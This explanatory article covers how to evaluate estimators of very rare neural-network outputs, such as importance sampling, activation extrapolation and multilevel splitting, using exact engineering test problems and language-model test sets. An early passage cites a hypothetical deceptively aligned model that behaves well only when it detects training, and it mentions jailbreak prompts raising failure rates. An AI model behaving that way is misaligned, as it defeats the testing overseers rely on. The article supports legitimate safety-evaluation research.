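# How to score estimators of very small probabilities in neural networks

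## What a rare-probability estimator does and why it is hard to check

A rare-probability estimator estimates how often a neural network produces a specified kind of output when that output is too rare to measure by counting. The usual way to measure a failure rate is to run the network many times and count the failures. This takes a great deal of computation when a failure happens once in a million or a billion runs. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed methods for language models (the networks behind chatbots, which read and produce text) that aim to estimate such rates with far fewer runs.

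Much of the interest in estimating very small probabilities comes from the scale at which language models are used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would occur two or three times.

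The other motive is that the mix of inputs changes after release. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that inputs that almost never occur in training can become much more likely later, for instance because users search for them deliberately, as with jailbreak prompts. If the new mix makes each input at most R times as likely as before, the failure probability can grow by at most a factor of R, so with R at a million, a probability of 10⁻⁹ could become 10⁻³. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, describes an extreme case: a deceptively aligned model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. The post proposes choosing a distribution of test inputs so broad that every possible deployment input has some probability,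 however tiny, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output under it. Wu and Hilton caution that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so demanding that the model could not meet it by accident.

### The quantity

Wu and Hilton's formal statement needs a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x); an input distribution D, a formally specified rule for drawing inputs at random; and a yes-or-no property C, which equals 1 when the output has the feature of interest and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

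p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The probability p depends on the model, the input distribution D and the property C together, so "the probability that this model fails" has no value until someone has fixed both D and C. The target output is the output, or property of the output, that C specifies. C can be as simple as "the output is this particular word", or it can be more elaborate. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising "the model writes buggy code" by passing the code to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in yes. In that case p is the probability that GPT-4's reply ends in yes, whether or not the code actually contains bugs.

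Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a score called a logit, and the logits determine how probable each token is as the next one. Argmax decoding, also called decoding at temperature zero, always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same input always yields the same output. At higher temperatures, the software draws the next token at random. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the input and the logits.

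Here, p is the true probability and p̂ is an estimate of it. Wu and Hilton use p for the truth and q for the estimate, while Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use q for the truth and p for the estimate, so copying a formula from one paper to the other without swapping the letters reverses the errors.

### What naive sampling can resolve

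Naive sampling draws n independent inputs from D, runs the model on each, and returns the fraction of runs in which the target output occurs. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the standard deviation of an unbiased estimator as a fraction of the true value:

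relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p this is very nearly 1/√(np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of hits. The table applies the formula with n = 65,536 (2¹⁶), roughly the number of model calls that Wu and Hilton allowed each method.

| True probability p | Expected hits | Relative error | Chance of no hit at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 65.5 | 12% | practically 0 |
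| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 391% | 93.7% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 12,353% | 99.993% |

At one in a thousand, naive sampling works well and a more sophisticated method is unnecessary. At one in a million, it does worse than a relative error of 391% suggests. The estimate can only be a multiple of 1/65,536, so no run can come close to the true value. It gives either 0 or at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifteen times too high. A result of 0 also carries almost no information about how small p is. As Wu and Hilton remark, it does not distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

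Solving the formula for n shows that a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, which is 10⁵ for a probability of 10⁻³, 10⁸ for 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ for 10⁻⁹. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of about 10¹¹ runs for the last case. The main difficulty in checking an estimator is that the only method that works for any model and any property without further assumptions is naive sampling, which the new estimators are meant to replace because it takes too many samples. Researchers can therefore check an estimator only where they have drawn a very large sample, or where the problem has some special structure that gives the answer another way. They can only extrapolate from these cases to the problems for which people actually want the estimator.

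### Random inputs and random outputs

Published work puts the randomness in two different places. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu after them, draw the input at random and use argmax decoding, so that everything after the draw is deterministic. Their p is the fraction of inputs for which a chosen token has the highest logit. The other line of work holds the prompt fixed and lets the model generate its answer at random. Its p is the fraction of answers, among endlessly many to the same prompt, that have the property. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of any one answer as a product over its tokens:

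Pr(answer | prompt) = ∏ₜ Pr(token t | prompt and all earlier tokens).

Formally, the two settings are one problem, since the random numbers used in decoding can be treated as part of the input, but in practice they measure different risks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and had another model judge the replies. Under argmax decoding, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful reply. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful reply. An estimate over random inputs with argmax decoding would count requests that lead to harmful replies only under sampling as perfectly safe.

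The fixed-prompt setting has the opposite limitation, because it ignores variation between prompts. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by multiple orders of magnitude, so an excellent estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another. A deployed chatbot receives varied prompts and samples its replies at random, so its failure rate is an average over both prompts and replies.

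The source of randomness also affects the method. With random inputs, the researcher has chosen D and can compute the probability of any input directly, but must search for inputs that trigger the target output. With random outputs, the model gives the probability of each answer token by token, and the researcher must search among answers, whose number grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

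### Three families of estimator

**Importance sampling** draws from a different distribution, in which the target output is more common, and corrects for the change by reweighting. Let P(x) be the probability of x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the replacement, usually called the proposal. Then

p = E[C(M(x))] for x drawn from P = E[(P(x)/Q(x)) · C(M(x))] for x drawn from Q,

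and the average of the weighted hits is unbiased so long as Q can produce everything that P can produce and that has the property. (For a fixed prompt, x stands for the answer.) Wu and Hilton build their proposals from the gradients of the target token's logit; Angell and colleagues add a vector to the activations that makes harmful replies more likely; Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights. The perfect proposal would be P restricted to the cases with the target output, and every weight would then equal p exactly, but constructing it requires knowing p. Actual proposals can fail by never reaching the target output, in which case the estimate is 0. They can also reach it by some routes and miss others, which is harder to notice. Suppose that two routes each contribute half of p, and that nearly every draw from Q follows one of them while one draw in a million follows the other. With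 65,536 samples, about 94% of runs return almost exactly p/2, with hardly any spread, and the rest return 8p or more. The average over many runs is p, as unbiasedness requires, yet no single run comes near it. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostic, which measures how uneven the observed weights are, can look healthy in such a case because the neglected route never enters the sample. Long answers make the problem worse, since the weight is a product of one ratio per token: a ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 tokens multiplies out to about 9,100.

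**Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to a model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare probability from its tail. It needs no example of the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the hash as random gives the probability immediately. Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations just before the logits for n inputs and splits each into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and returns the fraction in which the target token would have the highest logit. The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, but the construction guarantees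 only that they are uncorrelated. Any dependence between them biases the estimate, and more samples do not remove that bias. When Wu and Hilton used a much larger sample, the method's performance improved and then levelled off. Simpler fits are just as vulnerable to error, because the tail probability is very sensitive to the shape of the fitted distribution. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by six standard deviations is about 10⁻⁹, and overstating the standard deviation by a tenth makes the estimate about 25 times larger.

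**Multilevel splitting** breaks one very small probability into several moderate ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as x gets closer to producing the target output, and a ladder of levels L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K, with L₀ at minus infinity and the last level marking the event itself. Then

p = ∏ₖ Pr(s(x) ≥ Lₖ | s(x) ≥ Lₖ₋₁), for k from 1 to K.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine factors of one tenth, each of which can be roughly estimated from a few hundred samples. If a researcher could draw independent samples at every level, 65,536 samples shared among the nine levels would give a relative error of about 11%, against 12,353% for naive sampling. In practice, the algorithm discards the samples below each level, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random so that they spread over the region above the level. If they spread too slowly, the copies remain near-duplicates and parts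 of the region go unexplored. Parulekar and Liu apply the procedure to activations instead of text, which adds two sources of error. The samples come from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the method estimates the tail probability of that fitted distribution, and some of the sampled activations may correspond to no possible input. Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to partially written answers. They group the answers by how promising they look, continue more copies from the groups with few members, and adjust the weights to compensate. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are drawn, so a bad measure of progress makes the estimate noisier without shifting its average.

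### What decides a comparison

These methods fail in such different ways that the design of a test can determine which one scores best. Importance sampling tends to give zeros and occasional large overestimates, while extrapolation can give a stable answer that is consistently off. The choice of test problems matters because a target token that gradient search finds easily favours importance sampling, and a hash-like one favours extrapolation. Every score also depends on the reference probability, which researchers treat as the truth but which is often a sampled estimate with its own error. The loss function, which turns the gap between p̂ and p into a number, sets the penalty for an estimate of zero and for being ten times too low as against ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that changing the loss reversed the order of two methods. Repetition matters because a single run cannot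 separate bias from bad luck, as the two-route example shows. The compute budget matters too, because a method that trains a proposal uses a lot of compute before it draws its first sample, and a comparison that counts only the samples leaves that compute out.

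## Testing an estimator on problems whose answer is known exactly

Structural engineers also estimate very small failure probabilities, and they have test problems whose answers are known from a formula or a very accurate computation. An estimator meant for neural networks should pass some of these first. Each run takes very little compute, so a researcher can repeat a test thousands of times.

Each problem has a limit-state function g, which takes a vector u of random inputs and returns a number that is positive when the structure holds and zero or negative when it fails. The failure probability is p = Pr[g(u) ≤ 0]. In most problems, u has d independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For a language model, g(u) ≤ 0 corresponds to C(M(x)) = 1, but g also gives a margin, so a value of 0.1 usually means that the structure came closer to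 failing than a value of 3.

Engineers often report the reliability index β instead of p. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, then

β = −Φ⁻¹(p), or equivalently p = Φ(−β).

A probability of 10⁻³ corresponds to a β of 3.09, 10⁻⁶ to 4.75 and 10⁻⁹ to 6.00. Errors look small when measured in β. If the true β is 6 and a method returns 5.9, the estimate is less than 2% off in β but 84% too high in p.

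### A flat boundary in any number of dimensions

The simplest test has the limit-state function

g(u) = β√d − (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d).

The sum of d independent standard normals has standard deviation √d, so dividing it by √d gives a standard normal variable. Failure means that this variable exceeds β, so p = Φ(−β) for every d, and a researcher can set the rarity and the dimension separately. *Reliability problems*, an online catalogue from TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, includes the case with β = 5 and d = 10. It lists p as 2.92 × 10⁻⁷, about 2% above the exact value, Φ(−5) = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

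This problem exposes coding errors, such as a missing constant in an importance weight. It also shows how well a method works in high dimensions. The nearest failing point lies at distance β from the origin, while a typical draw lies at a distance of about √d. In 100 dimensions, ordinary draws are about 10 from the origin, already further out than the nearest failure at 4.75, but they do not fail, because they point in the wrong direction. Suppose an importance sampler simply widens the distribution, giving every coordinate a standard deviation of 1.5. Each coordinate that doesn't affect failure then multiplies the mean square of the weights by 1.5²/√(2 × 1.5² − 1), or about 1.2. Going from 2 dimensions to 100 therefore multiplies the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by roughly 70 million. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004)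 warned more generally that procedures that work well in low dimensions may become impractical in high ones. A sampler that shifts the distribution towards the nearest failing point avoids this growth and is very efficient here.

A flat boundary is ideal for any method that looks for a single nearest failing point. Each of the other problems in the table lacks something that such a method, or another common shortcut, depends on. These other problems all have standard normal inputs, except for the sum of exponentials and the queue.

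| Problem | Failure occurs when | p | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | u₁ + … + u_d ≥ β√d | Φ(−β) | coding errors, poor scaling with dimension |
| Four-branch system | the smallest of four functions (below) is ≤ 0 | 2.225 × 10⁻³ | missed failure regions |
| Product of two variables | u₁u₂ ≥ 12.5 or u₁u₂ ≤ −12.5 | 8.04 × 10⁻⁷ | missed regions, which can be counted |
| Two unequal regions | u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | reliance on a misleading score |
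| Curved boundary, 100 variables | 0.1(u₂² + … + u₁₀₀²) − u₁ ≤ 4.5 | 3.79 × 10⁻⁴ | search outwards from the centre |
| Sum of 20 exponential variables | sum ≤ 8.951 | 9.91 × 10⁻⁴ | assumption of a normal tail |
| Queue overflow | the queue reaches N before it empties | 1/(2ᴺ − 1) | weights that go wrong over long sequences |

### Several failure regions

The four-branch system is a standard test with two inputs. It fails when any one of four components fails, so g is the smallest of

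- g₁ = 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² − (u₁ + u₂)/√2
- g₂ = 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂)/√2
- g₃ = (u₁ − u₂) + k/√2
- g₄ = (u₂ − u₁) + k/√2

where k is usually 6 or 7. No simple formula gives p, but brute force does very well with so cheap a function. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, drew 10⁹ samples and obtained 2.2249 × 10⁻³ for k = 7, with a relative error of about 0.07%. Yeh also split the total by component: about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ for each of the first two and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for each of the others.

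The split shows how much a method underestimates p when it misses a region. A method that finds only the first two regions returns 79% of p, and one that misses only g₁ returns about 60%. These errors are small on a scale of orders of magnitude, and a test with an imprecise reference value or few repetitions would not detect them, so it is better to score each region separately. Yeh counts a region as learned if its estimate is between half and twice its true probability.

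For higher dimensions Yeh built a version with an exact answer. The four components are 3 − u₁, 3 + u₁, 3.25 − u₂ and 3.5 + u₂, the other 18 or 98 variables have no effect, and

p = 1 − [1 − 2Φ(−3)][1 − Φ(−3.25) − Φ(−3.5)] = 3.5073 × 10⁻³.

Larger constants make failure rarer. With constants of 5, 5, 5.25 and 5.5, p is 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also makes failure rarer by adding a constant to a four-component function.

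Yeh's experiments show that a search can do badly on such systems. The methods tested fit a surrogate, a statistical approximation of g that takes little compute to evaluate, and choose where to evaluate g next. When they chose points by gradient search from many starting points, the surrogate failed to learn at least one region in 59 of 60 runs on three systems with four regions each. Across all methods, 198 runs ended with an unlearned region, and every one of them underestimated p. Most had run out of budget, but 17 had met a stopping rule that requires an estimated relative error of at most 2%. Their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true value. The error estimate did not reveal the problem because it was computed from the same surrogate that had failed to learn the region.

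Extra samples may not help either. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) used a problem with three failure regions and p of about 3.5 × 10⁻³. A method with a single proposal distribution had a root-mean-square relative error of 0.84 with 50 samples per iteration and 0.73 with 200. Four times the samples would have halved the error if it had been pure sampling noise. The paper's own method, with six proposals, went from 0.098 to 0.033. More proposals do not always help, though. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* found that adding components to an existing method could make it worse, possibly because the weights became unbalanced.

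In the product problem, p is the probability that the product of two independent standard normals is above 12.5 or below −12.5. The four regions where this happens are mirror images, so each contributes exactly a quarter of p, and a method that finds only three of them returns 75% of p. TNO's catalogue lists p as 7.65 × 10⁻⁷. The product has the density K₀(|t|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, and integrating this over both tails gives 8.04 × 10⁻⁷. The listed value is therefore 5% too low, which is more than the rounding difference described in the catalogue. Where a formula exists, researchers should use it to recompute the published reference value.

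In these examples a missed region costs at most a factor of a few. The catalogue's problem with two unequal regions can cost a factor of a hundred. Its limit-state function is the smaller of two pieces:

- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it

Failure needs u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, and the first condition accounts for 99% of p. A splitting method reaches failure through intermediate levels of g, where the proportions are very different. Among the inputs with g ≤ 0.3, about 99.5% have u₂ ≥ 2 and are on the way to the region u₂ ≥ 5, while only 0.5% are on the way to u₁ ≥ 4. A run with a few hundred samples can easily lose that 0.5% and then return roughly Φ(−5), which is about 110 times too low, even though every factor in its product may look well estimated.

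### Curved boundaries and skewed sums

In the problem with 100 variables, the origin fails because g is −4.5 there. Random inputs almost never fail, because the sum of the 99 squares is usually near 99. The classical first-order reliability method finds the boundary point nearest the origin and replaces the boundary with a flat one there. That point is at u₁ = −4.5, with every other coordinate zero. Since the origin is on the failing side, the method estimates the failure probability as Φ(4.5), or 99.9997%. The true value is 3.79 × 10⁻⁴. An estimator that searches outwards from a typical or average input, assuming that the average input is safe, can make the same mistake.

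The sum of exponentials tests a different shortcut, which is to sample the sum, fit a normal distribution and read the probability off its tail. Each of the 20 variables has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when their sum is at most 8.951. The sum follows an Erlang distribution, whose exact formula gives a failure probability of 9.91 × 10⁻⁴. A normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 4.47 gives 6.7 × 10⁻³, nearly seven times too high. Activation extrapolation with a normal fit applies the same shortcut to a network's logits. The error is sizeable at a probability of one in a thousand, even though a sum of 20 independent terms looks close to normal near its centre.

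### A queue that overflows

The problems so far draw one vector at random. Language models generate text step by step, and a queue is the simplest rare-event problem that works in that way. Suppose that customers arrive at random at half the rate at which a single server can deal with them. Each change in the length of the queue is then an arrival with probability 1/3 and a departure with probability 2/3, independently of what came before. Starting from one customer, the probability that the queue reaches length N before it empties is, by the classical gambler's ruin formula,

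p = 1/(2ᴺ − 1).

This gives 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ for N = 10, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for N = 20 and 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for N = 30, which covers the range from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

The queue lets a researcher check the intermediate results as well as the final one. For multilevel splitting, the natural levels are the queue lengths. The chance of getting from length k to k + 1 before the queue empties is (2ᵏ − 1)/(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1), which gives 1/3, 3/7, 7/15 and so on, so the researcher can find which level's estimate is wrong. For importance sampling, the researcher can swap the arrival and departure probabilities so that arrivals become more common. Every path that reaches N then has the same weight, 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾, whatever its length, so unequal weights among these paths indicate a bug. This is a useful test for methods that reweight a language model's answers token by token.

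### Organised benchmarks

A researcher who chooses the test problems, knows the answers and tunes the method can easily favour it without meaning to. In an organised benchmark, several teams work on the same problems. The best-known benchmark in this field grew out of a 2004 proposal by the Institute of Engineering Mechanics at the University of Innsbruck. *Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems* (Schuëller and Pradlwarter, 2007) gives an overview. An earlier version describes three problems with many random variables, covering linear and non-linear structures, and lists accuracy and computational efficiency as the two criteria.

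Multilevel splitting, which engineers call subset simulation, did well. *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems* (2007) reports that three variants were all effective in high dimensions, and that using knowledge of the particular structure saved some computation. In *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*, Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007) entered a variant that divides the failure region into subregions and adds up their probabilities. The methods' developers wrote both papers, so the results are better evidence that splitting can handle many dimensions than that it beats the alternatives.

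TNO's Black-box Reliability Challenge of 2019, organised by Rózsás and Slobbe, guarded better against tuning. According to TNO's announcement, the performance functions (another name for limit-state functions) stayed on the organisers' servers, and only the organisers knew the problems until the results came out. Participants submitted inputs and received values of g. The organisers expected different methods to excel on different sets of problems, according to *Challenge problems*, their description of the test sets. The first set had 16 problems with a single limit-state function each, and the second had 11 that combined several or switched between formulas.

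The organisers plotted each submitted β against the reference, along with the number of evaluations used, but removed the participants' names and gave no ranking. The plots therefore show how far apart the submissions were, but not which method to prefer. The problems are more useful for later work, although they provide little evidence about how estimators perform on the rarest events. According to the catalogue, 11 of the 27 have p above 10⁻³, where naive sampling is good enough. Only five are below 10⁻⁶, and the rarest is 1.46 × 10⁻⁷. Some of the catalogue's entries are also inconsistent. For a problem with 225 variables from the 2007 benchmark, it lists p as 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ and β as 3.43, but a β of 3.43 corresponds to a probability of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, five times the listed value.

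After a workshop in Delft in February 2020, the organisers asked for volunteers to run the next round. The most similar recent event, DNV's *UQ Challenge 2025*, also gives participants a black-box simulator, but their task is to build a model of the uncertainty and optimise a design. Newer comparisons of rare-event methods come mostly from single research groups. Yeh's comparison is unusual because Yeh fixed the hypotheses, problems and statistical tests before the main runs and dated every later change, though the record was internal and not publicly registered. The method Yeh chose as the main candidate won only 6 of 110 accuracy comparisons and lost 40.

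Engineers usually measure computation by the number of limit-state evaluations, because one evaluation of a real structure can require a long finite-element simulation that takes far more time than everything else. This favours surrogates, which do a lot of side computation to save evaluations. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) surveys and benchmarks such methods. In *AK-MCS-C2* (2026), four of them came within about 8% of the reference on the four-branch system with k = 7 after 51 to 66 evaluations, whereas naive sampling needs about 45,000 for a relative error of 10%. An evaluation of a neural network is one pass through the model, so the side computation may take as long as the evaluations it saves.

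### From formulas to trained networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) brought multilevel splitting from this tradition to neural networks. Its property function s(x) is a limit-state function with the sign reversed, so failure means s(x) ≥ 0. For an image classifier, s is the highest wrong-class logit minus the logit of the right class, and the input is a fixed image with small, uniformly distributed random changes to its pixels. The algorithm sets each level so that a tenth of its N samples pass it, copies those samples, and moves every copy M times at random. It returns zero if the running estimate falls below a floor, because otherwise it would never finish on a network that cannot fail.

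Their first experiment used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification, which proves whether any violating input exists. Of 500 properties, 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting, with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, gave the right verdict on all 500. Its estimates agreed closely with naive sampling for the more common violations, but for 8 of the rarest, naive sampling found no violation in 10¹⁰ samples. Verification shows only that p is above zero, so for those 8 the experiment confirms that violations exist but not that splitting estimated their probability correctly.

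Webb and colleagues report about 3 seconds for a typical splitting run against 3 minutes for naive sampling. For more common events, this comparison makes naive sampling look slower than it needs to be, because it always drew 10¹⁰ samples. At a p of 10⁻³, naive sampling needs only 100,000 evaluations for a relative error of 10%, while splitting uses about 30 million, at ten million per level.

Comparing splitting with the reference values also revealed a bias. Splitting is unbiased in theory if it can sample perfectly at every level. But when Webb and colleagues kept a quarter or half of the samples at each level instead of a tenth, the estimates moved away from the naive ones, and the gap was larger for rarer violations. The error bars over 30 runs were almost too small to see, so repetition alone would not have revealed the bias.

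On images, the range Webb and colleagues could check shrank as the networks grew. For two-layer classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, the reference estimate came from 5 × 10⁹ naive samples, which gives a relative error of 10% for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For a network with about two million parameters, it came from 5 × 10⁶ samples, which give the same accuracy only down to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Splitting agreed with naive sampling wherever there were enough naive samples for a comparison. Elsewhere, Webb and colleagues set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, around 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and naive sampling cannot check values near that. They add that the method may miss failures in a set of inputs with probability below the floor, which matters when an adversary is looking for such failures. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) extended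 this use of reliability engineering by turning the estimate into a statistical test of whether p is below a chosen critical level, with guarantees that hold for finite samples.

Unlike the textbook problems, these classifiers have learned structure, so a tester cannot list their failure regions in advance and check which ones a method missed. But their inputs are still continuous. Changing a pixel by a thousandth usually changes s only slightly, so a copied sample can move away from its original and stay above the current level. In a prompt, by contrast, a token can only be replaced with another token, and one replacement can change the meaning of the whole prompt.

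Language models also have no natural distance to failure. In the flat-boundary problem, β is the distance from the origin to the nearest failing input. A language model's p can still be converted into a β, but that β doesn't measure a distance between inputs. When the target output is a single token, the gap between its logit and the highest logit can replace g. But if the model computes a hash function, a small gap doesn't help choose the next input to try. When the property is another model's yes-or-no judgment of a text, g has only two values, so a splitting method has no intermediate levels unless the researcher devises a finer score.

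## Choosing the input distributions and target outputs

A researcher who tests an estimator on a language model has to choose the inputs and define failure, both of which are already specified in the engineering problems. These choices can determine which method looks best. Two published test sets illustrate the options. Wu and Hilton's uses random inputs, and Yang and colleagues' uses random replies to a fixed prompt.

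### Eight distributions of random tokens

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. All three have a width of 512 (the number of activations at each token position between layers) and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and they learned from web text and Python code. The researchers defined eight input distributions. In each, the input has a fixed length k, and the token at each position is independent of all the others:

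D = D₁ × D₂ × … × D_k.

| Name | Length in tokens | What the inputs look like | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | random hexadecimal strings | development |
| camel | 33 | capitalised word pieces common in Python code | development |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending with a colon | development |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" | development |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation | final test |
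| english | 26 | English words and punctuation | final test |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word pieces | final test |
| icl | 29 | a repeating pattern of letters and words | final test |

The hex distribution uses only tokens made up of the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Each token's weight is its frequency in long random hexadecimal strings, so an input looks like an encryption key.

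The name icl stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. An input begins, for example, "A for American R for Return C for crack", and continues until the letters spell ARCTHEORY. It ends with one more letter, chosen uniformly at random, and a final "for". Each of the nine words is drawn at random from those that start with the right letter, weighted by their frequency in English. Only these words and the last letter vary, which is 10 of the 29 tokens. A model that has picked up the pattern should continue with a word that starts with the last letter. A target token can therefore be rare because it fits no letter, or because it fits one but the model nearly always outputs a more common word instead.

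For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used all of them. This gives a total of 5,926 targets instead of 6,144.

They matched the compute budget to this range so that naive sampling would almost never find a token this rare, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition could in theory reach the bottom of the range. This setup leaves plenty of room to improve on naive sampling, but it can't show how rare a token must be before a more complicated method is worth using.

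### Development and held-out distributions

To avoid tuning their methods to the test, Wu and Hilton used only the first four distributions during development and finalised the methods before trying the other four. They report qualitatively the same results on both sets of four.

The published scores support this for the broad ranking, since both importance samplers had a lower average loss than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on each half and for all three models. The ranking of the two importance samplers is less stable. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling shifts the token probabilities at each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. On the 2-layer model, the random walk did better on the development half, with an average loss of 1.68 against 1.98,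 but worse on the held-out half, with 1.63 against 1.41. Over all eight distributions the two averages differ by 0.04, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the eight pairs of scores, is 0.26, so even eight distributions were too few to separate the two samplers.

The development half consists of hexadecimal strings and scrambled Python, while the held-out half is mostly scrambled English and Spanish. This makes the split a harder test than a random one, since a method developed on code has to work on prose. But if a method had done much worse on the held-out half, it would have been unclear whether it was overfitted or simply inaccurate on prose.

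Wu and Hilton also did some tuning on the held-out distributions. Both importance samplers have a temperature setting, unrelated to the decoding temperature, which controls how strongly they favour promising tokens. Wu and Hilton tuned it separately for every distribution by trying nine values from 0.2 to 5 on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Someone applying the method to a new distribution could do the same, because naive sampling can measure probabilities that large. The held-out scores therefore describe a method that is retuned for each distribution, which takes some extra compute. The best setting for the position-by-position sampler varied from 0.30 to 5. The value of 5, for hex on the 4-layer model, was the highest they tried, so a wider search might have found a better one. They also fitted a correction to each method's estimates on each distribution. This is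 a less realistic test of the methods, because they fitted the correction for each target to the reference probabilities of the other rare targets, which a real user would not have.

The input distributions used during development also help determine which methods reach the final comparison. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes early trials of estimators that track the means and covariances of the activations layer by layer. They did poorly because the activations were far from normally distributed, especially when the inputs had few possible values. With more varied inputs, such an estimator might have been included in the published results.

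### Events in generated text

Yang and colleagues evaluate their method on 319 events, each a combination of a model, an output length and a target. The models are GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, an open Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Each model has a single prompt, "Once upon a time" for GPT-2 Small and "Tell me a story" for Gemma-2. Outputs are 10, 30 or 50 tokens long for GPT-2 Small and 10 tokens long for Gemma-2.

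| Event | Number | Range of reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A given token appears anywhere in the output | 246 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three given tokens appear in order, with gaps allowed | 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Three given tokens appear in any order | 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.6 × 10⁻³ |
| A profanity classifier's score passes a cutoff | 63 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.28 |

The profanity classifier gives every token a weight, adds up the weights of the tokens in the output, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Raising the cutoff for this score makes the event rarer. Yang and colleagues used 21 cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.999.

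The set contains fewer distinct tests of rare events than its total of 319 suggests. Fifty-eight of the events have probabilities above one in a thousand, including 56 of the 63 profanity events. The profanity events are also nested, since any output that scores above 0.999 also scores above 0.99, so neighbouring cutoffs test almost the same thing. Some tokens also recur at several lengths. The token "RandomRedditor" is among the ten rarest GPT-2 targets at all three lengths, and its probability rises from 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for 10 output tokens to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for 50. This nearly fourfold rise for five times the length suggests that the token has a tiny chance of appearing at every position, mostly regardless of context. If so, a proposal can reach the event by raising that token's probability everywhere, which is easier than finding the particular contexts in which an ordinary word would appear.

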